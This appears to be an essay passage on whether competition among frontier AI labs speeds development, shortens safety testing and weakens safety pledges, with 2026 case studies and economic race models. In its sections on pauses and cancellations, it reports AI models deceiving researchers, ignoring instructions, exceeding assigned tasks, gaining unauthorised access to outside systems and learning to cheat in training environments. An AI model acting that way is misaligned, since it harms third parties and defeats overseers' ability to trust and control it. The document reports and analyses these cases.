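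The estimate of the speed-up is uncertain. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other labs. Most of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says that Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

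That reason for the redactions is itself a response to challengers, but it shows Anthropic trying to slow its rivals down, which it could do whatever its own pace. METR tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, with other factors probably more important in late 2025. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) mentions informal reports from Anthropic staff that internal models speed up their work about twelvefold. A lab with tools like that would advance faster even without challengers. But challengers may well influence how much computing power the lab gives the AI systems that do its research, so the effects of better tools and of competition can't be fully separated.

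A challenger can give a leader a reason to release later. Sottiaux said Astra was probably OpenAI's biggest competitive advantage while nobody else could use it. A public release also takes work that doesn't help build the next model. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, lists safeguards against misuse, user interfaces, arrangements with cloud companies, and legal and publicity work. Patel expects a lab racing to build far more capable AI to see less and less point in this work, which would widen the gap between its internal and public models.

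A lab that withheld a model to keep ahead of its rivals would lose sales in the meantime, which is a strong reason to keep releasing as long as it depends on customers to pay for computing power. Safety is another reason for delay. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that both labs have struggled to make far more powerful internal models safe enough to release. Outsiders can't tell whether a lab is withholding a model to keep ahead of its rivals or because the model is dangerous.

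Measures from inside the labs would therefore be more useful than release dates. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three: how much of the research AI does itself, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the lab divides its computing power. The third would help most in detecting a response to challengers. If a leading lab moved chips from serving customers to training new models in the weeks after a rival's release, the timing would be hard to explain by better research tools.

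## Whether leading AI labs have tested less under threat

Some outside testers have had far less time with recent models than testers had with GPT-4, and people familiar with OpenAI's testing have blamed competition. But in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic withheld models, paused training and cancelled a release while each had the other close behind. Most of the evidence on both points comes from the labs or from people who depend on them for access, because few outsiders can see how long a lab tests its models.

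### From months to days

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. In *Our approach to AI safety* (2023), the company wrote that it had spent more than six months in between making the model safer. It spent part of that time adjusting the model rather than testing it. When the work began, ChatGPT did not exist and OpenAI had few customers to lose.

OpenAI had customers and rivals by May 2024, when it released GPT-4o. Verma, Tiku and Zakrzewski (2024), in the Washington Post's *OpenAI promised to make its AI safe*, reported that staff had squeezed a new set of tests for catastrophic risks into a single week to meet a launch date that OpenAI's leaders had set. OpenAI said that the launch had been stressful for its teams but that it had not cut corners on safety.

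In April 2025, Criddle's *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time*, in the Financial Times, cited eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing. They said that staff and outside groups now had days for tests that had once taken months, and that some testers were getting less than a week with the forthcoming o3. One person who had tested GPT-4 said testers had found some of its dangerous capabilities only two months into the tests. OpenAI said it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation.

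METR had longer with the same model. It reported receiving access to o3 and the smaller o4-mini three weeks before their release. It still considered this a relatively short time and expected that more effort would have drawn better performance out of the models.

The most recent figure is from Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (July 2026), in which some outside testers said they were getting far less time with models before release, in some cases days instead of weeks.

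| Model | Who tested | Time | Who reported the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 2022–23 | OpenAI, with outside experts | More than six months, including adjustments | OpenAI |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | OpenAI's staff | A week for tests of catastrophic risks | People familiar with the tests |
| o3, April 2025 | Some testers | Less than a week | People familiar with the tests |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | Three weeks | METR |
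| Several labs' models, by July 2026 | Some outside testers | Days instead of weeks | Testers who spoke to Axios |

The decline from GPT-4 is probably real, because no later figure is close to six months. But the table doesn't show a steady fall. It mixes figures for a lab's whole safety effort, for one set of tests, and for individual outsiders' access. Access can also vary a lot for a single model, as the two figures for o3 show, so a tester who had only days may not be typical.

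Outside testers usually receive a model near the end of its development, but the lab's own staff can test unfinished versions for months before that. A short period of outside testing therefore doesn't show that the lab's own testing was short. Only the GPT-4o figure and part of the 2025 reporting concern a lab's own testing, and both are about OpenAI. Very little public information is available about how long Anthropic or Google tests its models.

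### How much testing fits into a week

The value of a week of testing depends on what the tester is allowed to do. Axios found that outside researchers often share a single connection to the model with other testers and quickly reach its usage limit. In a hypothetical example, a thorough evaluation takes 20,000 test runs. A team that can do 4,000 runs a day needs five days, but a team limited to 500 a day needs forty. Raising the limit to 4,000 would help the slower team as much as delaying the release by five weeks.

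A lab that was short only of time would raise the limit on testers, since doing so would use some computing power but wouldn't delay the release. The limits therefore suggest that the date of the next release isn't the only constraint on testing. Chips are also scarce, and those used by testers can't serve customers or train models. A challenger could still be part of the reason for the limits, because competition makes each chip more valuable to the lab.

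Better tests have also become more expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a harder version of one cybersecurity test would require buying details of unpublished software flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 each. A lab that spends billions of dollars a quarter on computing power can afford that far more easily than a small evaluator can.

Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, said testers get short windows and limited access because labs let them in voluntarily. Testers "have to stay on their good side", he said. This explanation doesn't depend on the threat of entry, because a lab with no challengers could treat outsiders the same way. It also means testers may be reluctant to complain in public, so the worst cases may never reach the press.

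Longer testing isn't necessarily better either, because models increasingly recognise tests. In its later assessment of its security incidents, Anthropic wrote that reliably finding a model's most concerning behaviour before release "remains challenging". Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluator Apollo Research, argues that a badly aligned model could already do harm during training or internal tests. If so, a careful lab should start testing earlier, and the number of days before a public release matters less than it once did.

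Anthropic has described a lapse in thoroughness that would not show up in the number of days spent testing. Its models practise on many thousands of computer-based tasks, called reinforcement learning environments, and a badly designed one can teach a model to cheat. By the spring of 2026, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company was producing these environments faster than its systems could check them. It froze all changes to them for roughly a month from April and found problems in more than 10% of them. Human reviewers had also wrongly dismissed some warnings from automated checks.

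This is the clearest admission by a leading lab that its safety checks had fallen behind its pace of development. But Anthropic attributed the backlog to the growing number of environments and did not name rivals as the reason for that growth. It also stopped to clear the backlog when it was arguably the leader and OpenAI was catching up.

### Whether competition shortened the tests

To conclude that a challenger led a lab to shorten its tests, we need evidence that the lab had planned to test for longer, people who name the challenger as the reason, and no ordinary explanation for the change. We need similar evidence to conclude that a challenger led a lab to release a model earlier.

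The reports on OpenAI give some evidence that it tested less under threat. People who spoke to the Financial Times, and who were in a position to know, said the company was hurrying to keep its competitive edge. Leaders set the GPT-4o launch date before the tests were complete, so the deadline determined how long the tests lasted. OpenAI launched the model one day before Google's annual developer conference, which looks like more than a coincidence. But even if OpenAI chose the date to upstage Google, it is hard to say how much longer the tests would otherwise have run, because there is no published testing plan.

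The ordinary explanations for shorter testing are fairly strong. Automation has made tests faster, and a new version of a familiar model may need less work than GPT-4 did, because the lab already has the tests and knows where the last version was weak. Testing teams also have more models to test. If OpenAI and Anthropic each release a major model every ten weeks, a team that tests all of them one at a time has five weeks for each, compared with more than twelve when the interval was 25 weeks. Testers would have less time with each model even if every lab had sped up only because its research tools had improved.

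Competition probably shortened some of OpenAI's tests in 2024 and 2025. The evidence is too limited to support the same conclusion about the other labs, or to estimate how many weeks of testing labs have lost to competition.

### Safety promises that depend on rivals

All three leading labs have published policies on how they will handle dangerous capabilities, and each policy includes a condition about what competitors do.

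In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its *Preparedness Framework* saying "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing its own safeguards won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer".

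The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* is looser. Google wrote that its adoption of the protocols "may depend on whether" other organisations adopt similar ones. Google can rely on this condition even if no rival has released anything dangerous, and it did not promise to announce doing so, so outsiders might not find out.

Anthropic went furthest in tying its caution to its competitive position. In the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023), the company promised to pause training if its safeguards could not keep up with its models. In February 2026 it replaced this with a narrower promise to delay development over catastrophic risks, which applies only while the company believes it has a "significant lead". Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time (in Perrigo's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, 2026) that unilateral commitments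 made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

The revision is good evidence that challengers made a leading lab weaken a safety promise. Kaplan gave rivals as the reason at the time, and the old promise shows what Anthropic had intended. The revision is weaker evidence that the lab tested less, since a lab can drop a promise and keep testing as much as before.

OpenAI's condition also depends on what a rival has already released, while Anthropic's depends on the size of its own lead. A careful challenger therefore doesn't allow OpenAI to relax its requirements, however close it comes. If the same challenger draws level with Anthropic, Anthropic's promise to delay no longer applies, even though its models are no less dangerous than before. Of the three conditions, Anthropic's comes closest to making the effect of a threat of entry part of company policy.

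A conditional promise can still be a strong one. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of two labs that share a danger, each can risk slowing down because it will speed up again if the other doesn't slow down too. A lab that promised to be careful whatever happened would not give its rival that reason to slow down. But conditional promises work only if each lab can tell what the other is doing, and all three policies let the lab judge whether its own condition applies. OpenAI's clause is easier to check because it requires the company to announce any change and publish evidence.

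OpenAI does not appear to have used the clause during its most serious safety decision of 2026. On August 7, it said it could not rule out "critical" hacking capabilities in its next model, Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed development because the framework required it to. OpenAI's later statement describes stricter requirements and no exemption based on a rival's conduct. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI has since said it will rewrite the framework, so the clause may change.

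### Models that leading labs held back in 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI each held back models or training at least twice between April and November 2026.

| Date | What the lab did | What prompted it | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public | The model's hacking ability | 8–12 weeks, until it released a comparable model with safeguards |
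| Summer | OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning | A security incident and early tests of Astra | Two weeks, and longer for its largest run |
| August | Anthropic paused its riskier reinforcement learning | Security incidents | Several weeks, and longer for some environments |
| September | OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra | Behaviour in internal tests | Permanently |
| November | Anthropic delayed pre-training its next model | A higher safety standard, with no incident behind it | At least six weeks |

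#### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7 but gave access only to a closed network of partners, because the model could find and exploit software flaws better than almost any person, according to dig.watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability*. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks* (2026) reported that by May 28 the company was planning to release equally capable models within weeks, citing "swift progress" on safeguards. In June it released such a model to everyone as Claude Fable 5, and gave a small group of vetted users the same model as Claude Mythos 5, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* (2026).

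Anthropic gave up two or three months of general sales of its best model. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 sixteen days after the April announcement, so customers who wanted a better model could turn to OpenAI.

The restriction also helped Anthropic by keeping the model away from rivals who might have trained their own on its answers, and by saving chips that a large public model would have used. Anthropic didn't have to slow its research either. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that by August the company had an unreleased model more capable than Mythos 5. The case shows that a leader that rivals are chasing will delay a release over safety, but it is weak evidence that such a leader will slow its progress.

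#### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI's pauses affected research directly. By August 18, 2026, when it published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It was still holding back its largest planned run while it did smaller ones to check its safeguards. It cited the early evidence about Astra and a July test in which its models gained unauthorised access to another company's systems as reasons for slowing down.

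Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused parts of its AI development over safety for the first time. The company had limited freedom to continue, because its framework already committed it to pause once a model reached the critical level.

OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It did not give a total cost, but estimated that monitoring an activity adds about 20% to the computing power that activity uses. It also kept a significant number of other research tasks on hold until they met the new standards, and prioritized safety work.

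OpenAI's nearest rival, Anthropic, was close. Four days earlier, SiliconANGLE had reported that Anthropic had a more capable unreleased model. According to Axios, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters that the company had to prepare for similar development elsewhere. He gave others' progress as a reason for more security work, but it could equally be a reason to hurry.

The pause left no visible gap in OpenAI's releases. GPT-6 Astra came out in early September, about a month after OpenAI had warned about it. That was eight weeks after GPT-5.6, a shorter gap than the one before GPT-5.6. Any lasting delay would show up in later models, which depended on the run that OpenAI was still holding back.

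#### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. The company cancelled it after the model disregarded instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks in internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026).

This cancellation is the best example of testing that changed what a leading lab did. OpenAI cancelled even though it expected a major improvement on a model it had launched only weeks earlier, and even though Anthropic was releasing new models almost every month. A lab that tested only for show would have had little reason to cancel.

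The cancellation probably set OpenAI back moderately. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, so its customers waited at most about six weeks longer for a better flagship model. It also still released the cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol on September 29, the day Gangwar's article appeared. The faults that testers found, such as ignoring instructions, would have annoyed paying customers as well as endangering other people. Competition gives a lab some reason to catch faults of that kind, so the cancellation is weaker evidence of how a lab would treat a danger that its customers don't notice.

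Two weeks earlier, Sam Altman had said that OpenAI's shift of focus towards safety would have a downside but would be worth it (Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026)).

#### Anthropic's summer pauses

When OpenAI announced its pause in August, Anthropic said its own guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might warrant a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Less than two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks, after its models had also gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. Most of that training had resumed by the end of August.

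The two labs' pauses probably overlapped, but neither lab seems to have been waiting for the other. Each had its own recent incident to deal with. Anthropic made its pause public only when it was mostly over, and the pause couldn't have persuaded the other lab to slow down too if that lab didn't know about it. Anthropic may have had other reasons for keeping quiet, but it had little chance of winning public credit while the pause lasted, which makes it more likely that it paused because it thought it had to.

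As a precaution, Anthropic also paused outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models and briefly paused its own. The tests had become dangerous because they involved models without their usual safeguards.

Earlier in the year, Anthropic had moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams had stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet set conditions before it could resume that work. Such a move leaves a lab with fewer new products at a time when customers could easily switch, but it affects the pace of capabilities less than moving the researchers who train models would.

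#### The delay to pre-training

On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model from November to January in order to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. He wrote that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one had prompted the decision (the passage appears in StanislavKrym's post). The summer pauses, by contrast, were used to fix something that had already gone wrong.

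Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical staff from capabilities work to alignment, security and related projects, on top of the dozens who moved earlier. According to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026), the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. Smaller experiments continue, and Amodei expects them to recover some of the lost time, "but far from all".

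A six-week delay uses up almost half of Anthropic's lead if its nearest rival is three months behind, and puts Anthropic behind if the rival is level. Amodei cited how close rivals were to show the size of the sacrifice, so the company does not seem to have been acting on its policy's promise to delay when it has a significant lead.

A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pre-training one set of models and would spend the six weeks on post-training, as it might have done anyway. The question is fair, since Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 only three weeks before the announcement, and nobody outside the company has published its original schedule. Another commenter replied that an insider would probably expose a false claim made so publicly. Moving more than 100 people is also harder to explain as part of the normal cycle.

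Two other measures disclosed in the essay bear directly on testing time. Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its safeguards against misuse improved, and had limited internal use of one frontier model until it had tested that model further.

### The delay that the government requested

OpenAI's staggered release of GPT-5.6 differs from these decisions because the US government asked for it. Altman told staff on June 24 that the government wanted the model to go first to a short list of trusted partners and would approve access customer by customer. Stan (2026) explains in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* that the request came out of talks with two government offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology policy. Stan describes it as the first time the US government had asked an American AI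 company in advance to restrict a launch.

OpenAI released the model to the public on July 9, fifteen days after Altman spoke to staff. Neither the delay nor the quick release afterwards is evidence about whether a lab pursued by rivals will choose caution.

### Slowing down with a rival close behind

The threat of entry may still have reduced caution in the 2026 cases. A lab that pauses for two weeks with a rival close behind might have paused for two months without one. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, describes OpenAI and Anthropic as trying to look attentive to safety without slowing so much that customers leave for a more capable model. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but called for "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

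The cases do show that a leading lab can slow down somewhat while others are racing. OpenAI cancelled a flagship model and remained close to the top. Anthropic kept its best model from the public in April and still led on revenue in July. The lead in AI changes often enough for a lab to fall a few weeks behind and catch up with its next model.

Most of these decisions followed an incident or an alarming test result. Choi and colleagues' model of AI releases predicts this, since a lab becomes less willing to rush as its expected loss from an unsafe AI system grows. Known dangers can therefore slow a lab even when rivals are close behind. Undiscovered dangers have no such effect, and labs may be cutting the testing time meant to find them. A lab could do too little routine testing and still respond seriously to any alarming results it got.

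Amodei also describes how competition might make labs more careful. When job candidates choose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice after a few candidates have done so. This is plausible because labs compete hard for researchers. But the evidence is his recollection, and the practices that impress recruits may not be the ones that delay releases.

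Anthropic has given one rough indication of how much rivals affect its caution. Amodei recommends a law that would stop labs from using a newly trained frontier model for capabilities research for at least 60 days. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait on its own, which *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes as experimental. The company may want to try a short wait first, and a law would have to allow for labs that get less done in the same time. But part of the 46-day difference is probably extra caution that Anthropic thinks it can't take unless its challengers have to wait too.

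## Whether a leader without challengers would go slower

Suppose every challenger closed overnight and nobody could start another lab. The leading lab would keep its models, staff, chips and customers. Any resulting slowdown in its capabilities work would be the effect of losing its challengers. Nobody can run this experiment on a real company, but we can ask which of the leader's motives would remain. Two economic models from 2026 also show how a lab's choices might change with the number of its rivals.

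### Motives that don't depend on challengers

New markets would give a leader without challengers a good reason to keep developing AI but a weaker reason to hurry, because no rival could take those markets first. If the leader released a model a year late, it would still get most of the income, only later, and in the meantime it could use its chips to serve existing customers.

Investors may not want a leader to slow down, even if it has no challengers. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Anthropic's leaked prospectus described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, and that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of roughly $1.4 trillion. Labs can justify such valuations only if their revenue grows enormously, whether or not they have rivals.

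Investors seem to accept some delay. Sam Altman said OpenAI would postpone its share offering until it could "make confident safety decisions". Anthropic's shares rose about 8% on the morning it announced its six-week delay to pre-training, according to Parekh (2026) in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*. One morning's trading is weak evidence, and the shares had fallen below their offer price the week before.

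Rivalry between states could also keep a lone American lab from slowing down. A Chinese lab is a commercial challenger too, but governments worry about losing military and political power, which could happen even if no customer switched. Amodei, who wants to slow down, still writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". The research organisation RAND modelled the race between nations as a trade-off between the benefits of being first and dangers such as an uncontrolled AI, and found that incentives favour speeding up.

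*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains why even a very large danger might not deter either rival from deploying. If a catastrophe would hurt both equally, whoever caused it, each expects the same loss whether it deploys first or second, so only the advantage of being first affects its choice. This holds only if each side believes the other will deploy anyway. A leader that could prevent the catastrophe by waiting would have to count the whole loss.

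Some people at the labs also want the benefits of AI soon. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Someone who believes this has reason to hurry even without a rival. The same belief can also be a reason for caution, since a catastrophe would destroy the benefits too, and Amodei draws that conclusion in his essay.

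Finally, a lone leader would speed up without trying to, because AI now helps to build AI. Amodei gives this as the main reason progress has been "drastically faster" since about the summer of 2026. A leader that lost its challengers today would still have its AI tools, so it would have to cut its research effort to hold progress at last year's rate.

### Racing for a prize that may not be worth having

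*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a firm's chance of being first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Safety makes AGI less likely to cause a catastrophe but slows its arrival. With more firms, each puts a larger share of its resources into speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more dangerous, even if the industry's total resources do not grow.

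Above a critical number of firms, they all race even though each expects AGI to do it more harm than good. A simple example with invented figures shows how this can happen. Suppose AGI is worth 20 to the firm that builds it, a catastrophe would cost every firm 100, and AGI has a 30% chance of causing one. Building it is then worth

0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 100 = −16.

A firm with no rivals would not build AGI. But if a rival is going to build it anyway, a firm that stays out still has a 30% chance of losing 100, so staying out has an expected value of −30. Winning the race is worth 14 more than losing it, so the firm races even though it would prefer that nobody have AGI.

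In this case the firm builds AGI only because it has rivals. An article by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three researchers work, uses the model to explain why some AI leaders call for regulation while investing billions in development. That may be right, but a simpler explanation is that those leaders think AGI will probably turn out well. Amodei writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small", which suggests he doesn't expect winning the race to leave him worse off.

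### What a month of delay costs a lab

Gan's quantitative model of the race follows three equal labs through what Gan calls the takeoff period, from the point where AI can automate machine learning engineering to the point where it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab uses 5% of its computing power for safety research and chooses how to divide the rest between capabilities research and serving customers. Safety knowledge builds up over time, so slower progress leaves more time to prepare for the most dangerous models. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out the future profits of all three.

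A lab that delays by a month loses in two ways. It receives its profits later, which lowers their value by 0.25% at a discount rate of 3% a year. It also becomes less likely to win a commercial prize that makes up half of what is at stake. Gan assumes that each month's head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 1.08, or 2.5 for a full year. The lower chance of winning therefore adds a loss of about 2.5%, for a total of 2.75%.

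In return, the catastrophe becomes less likely. But a delay by one lab removes only a third of the hazard that a delay by all three would remove. The lab will accept the month only if a delay by the whole industry would cut the hazard by three times 2.75%, or about 8.3%. Gan calls this figure the hurdle. (The percentages refer to cumulative hazard, which is close to a probability when it is small.) In general, the hurdle for a racing lab is

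N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π,

where N is the number of labs, r the monthly discount rate, κ the strength of the contest and π the prize's share of the total value. With three labs this is 3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × 0.5.

Under a common rule, all the labs delay together, so no lab's odds of winning change and the industry gets the full reduction in hazard. The hurdle is then only 0.25%, which comes from discounting. Of the remaining 8 percentage points in the racing hurdle, 0.5 arises because each lab ignores the hazard its research creates for its rivals, and 7.5 come from the contest for the prize.

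| Scenario | Computing power spent on capabilities research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two labs racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The common rule stops almost all research because smaller cuts slow the takeoff only a little. Cutting research from 50% to 25% of computing power lengthens the takeoff from 18 months to only 22, because the labs' computing power keeps growing and a slower lab has more of it when it reaches each level of capability.

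These numbers are illustrative, not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing labs use half their computing power for capabilities research and chose the contest strength to produce that result, so the model can't show how hard labs really race. But if they do race that hard, the model shows that impatience and shared hazard can't be the whole explanation, because together they account for a hurdle of only 0.75%. If the contest were half as strong, the three labs would use 8% of their computing power for capabilities research, and the probability of catastrophe would be 49%.

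The share of the danger that comes from the contest also depends on which change Gan makes first. If Gan removes the contest first, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the way to its level under the common rule. If Gan first makes each lab count all the hazard that its own research creates, the probability falls to 33%, and removing the contest then closes the remaining 39% of the gap. With a starting probability of 25% instead of 75%, the contest's share is 69% if it is removed first and 20% if it is removed second.

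### One lab instead of three

With a single lab, Gan's formula gives a hurdle of 0.25%, the same as under a common rule. A lone leader would therefore take 69 months instead of 18.

The model leaves out most of the motives for speed that a leader would still have without challengers, but a higher discount rate can stand in for some of them. Suppose that pressure from investors, or urgency about curing diseases, makes the leader discount the future at 20% a year instead of 3%. Its hurdle without challengers is then about 1.7% a month. Gan's model still implies a much slower takeoff without challengers, at 37 to 55 months, than with two equally impatient rivals, at under 15 months.

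The result changes if the danger is smaller. When the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, a month's delay removes much less hazard, and the same impatient leader would go almost as fast alone as Gan's three patient labs do in a race. (Both cases apply the model's formulas to a discount rate of 20%, which Gan does not consider.) In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a lone firm also races if the hazard is low enough. So a leader that thinks its technology is fairly safe may not slow down much when its challengers disappear, because it sees little to gain from waiting.

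Gan's model and the one by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues count only labs that are already racing, so a firm that might enter next year has no effect in either. Gan's labs also start together as equals, so none has a lead to defend. Removing two of them removes actual competition along with the threat of entry, so the threat alone can't account for the whole increase from 18 months to 69. But Gan leaves out the income that labs earn from customers during the takeoff, which would give a real leader with a profitable older model another reason to go slower once nobody could replace it.

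### Remedies compared

Gan's scenarios allow a rough comparison of ways to slow the race, all starting from three racing labs and a 75% probability of catastrophe.

| Change | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| One lab almost stops capabilities research | 57% |
| Two labs instead of three | 53% |
| Common rule that may delay the end of takeoff by at most 12 months | 47% |
| Each lab counts all the hazard its own research creates | 33% |
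| Common rule without a limit on delay | 6% |
| Every lab publishes its capabilities findings at once | 6% |

#### Fewer rivals

Having fewer labs helps, but much less than a rule that applies to every lab. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that consolidation can sometimes help. Dziuda told UChicago Harris that governments could limit the number of competitors and then support the remaining ones so they can pursue safety as well as speed. When there are few firms, extra resources can make AGI safer, so restricting computing power can backfire.

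The drawback is that one or two labs would have great power over prices and over who may use the technology, and neither model includes this. As an alternative, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues suggest a public AI project that puts safety first, which might lead private firms to be more careful too.

#### One lab's restraint

In Gan's model, when one lab cuts its capabilities research to 0.06% of computing power, its rivals cut theirs from 50% to 35%, because each now has only one serious competitor for the prize. The probability of catastrophe falls to 57%. This reduction is about 27% of what the same limit would achieve if it bound every lab. The share is only slightly higher for a milder limit: a lab that cuts research to 10% achieves 30% of the reduction that a common limit of 10% would.

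Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful because, in their model, a firm that can convincingly commit to caution makes its competitors slow down too, which can leave all of them better off. Gan finds that rivals could either slow down or speed up. If the prize is small compared with what every surviving lab keeps, they respond to slight restraint by speeding up.

#### Liability

Liability could make labs count the losses they cause to others. If it made them fully count the losses they cause one another, the labs in Gan's model would use about 3% of their computing power for capabilities research, and the probability of catastrophe would fall to 33%. In practice, a lab can't pay more than it owns, so liability is weakest for the worst outcomes.

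*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that fierce competition should lead firms to invest in preventing many types of accident, but that firms neglect the forward-looking research needed for catastrophic risks. Amodei wants regulation in addition to liability. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that liability "cannot do the job on its own".

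#### Publishing findings

In Gan's model, immediate publication would slow labs to the pace they would keep under a common rule, but real labs publish late and keep some research private. Published findings would also reach foreign labs, which the model leaves out. The catastrophe in the model is a loss of control over AI, so the model also leaves out the help that publication might give to criminals. Disclosing how much a lab spends on safety avoids both problems, but it doesn't slow the race in the same way, because rivals still can't use the lab's discoveries.

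### The dispute over pacing

A common rule has the largest effect in Gan's model, and in the autumn of 2026 several leading labs supported something like it. Amodei's September essay proposed three steps. First, every frontier company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Anthropic committed to doing this on its own. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments. The third step was coordination with authoritarian states. Amodei argued that spending an extra year or two on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

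Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, described the move as a rare moment of agreement among the major labs, although other forces still pushed for acceleration. In November, Amodei also proposed legal requirements, including testing and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a lab may use a much more capable model to improve the next one.

Critics such as Doctorow (2026) see a different motive. *How an AI moratorium can save AI bosses* argues that the companies are losing money on every customer, which they deny, and need to escape competition. It summarises their strategy as "If you can't impose switching costs, just eliminate the competition." Two days later, Doctorow repeated the charge in the title of a column, *AI’s big beasts aren’t really scared of their products*.

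The Washington Examiner opinion article *Anthropic Armageddon* compares Amodei's proposals to drug companies designing an approval process so costly that it keeps generic drugs off the market. It objects particularly to restrictions on open-source models, which would affect some of the leading labs' cheapest challengers.

Doctorow is right that customers can switch easily and that a common rule would greatly benefit the leading lab. If every lab slows by the same amount, they arrive in the same order, so the leader is less likely to be overtaken. But a rule can benefit the labs without being a trick. Bueno de Mesquita notes that firms may support common rules because they reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety. In both models, labs can do better in a slower race even if no competitor is kept out.

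The details of a rule are better evidence of whom it favors than its supporters' motives. A waiting period for the most capable models would mainly restrain the leader, because its challengers could keep using their own best models for research and might narrow the gap. Compulsory audits and resident evaluators cost a start-up proportionally far more than a company that spends billions of dollars a quarter on computing power, but a law could exempt smaller developers until their models reached the frontier. Open-weight models are the hardest case. Nobody can withdraw them after release, so restricting them could prevent harm, but it could also protect the leaders' sales.

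### What the White House Accord leaves free

On September 29, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each company promises four layers of protection: controls that monitor its models, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee.

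President Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to Basu. It has no penalties, though its text mentions that the steps might later become law. Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Amodei signed but told reporters it was only "a start".

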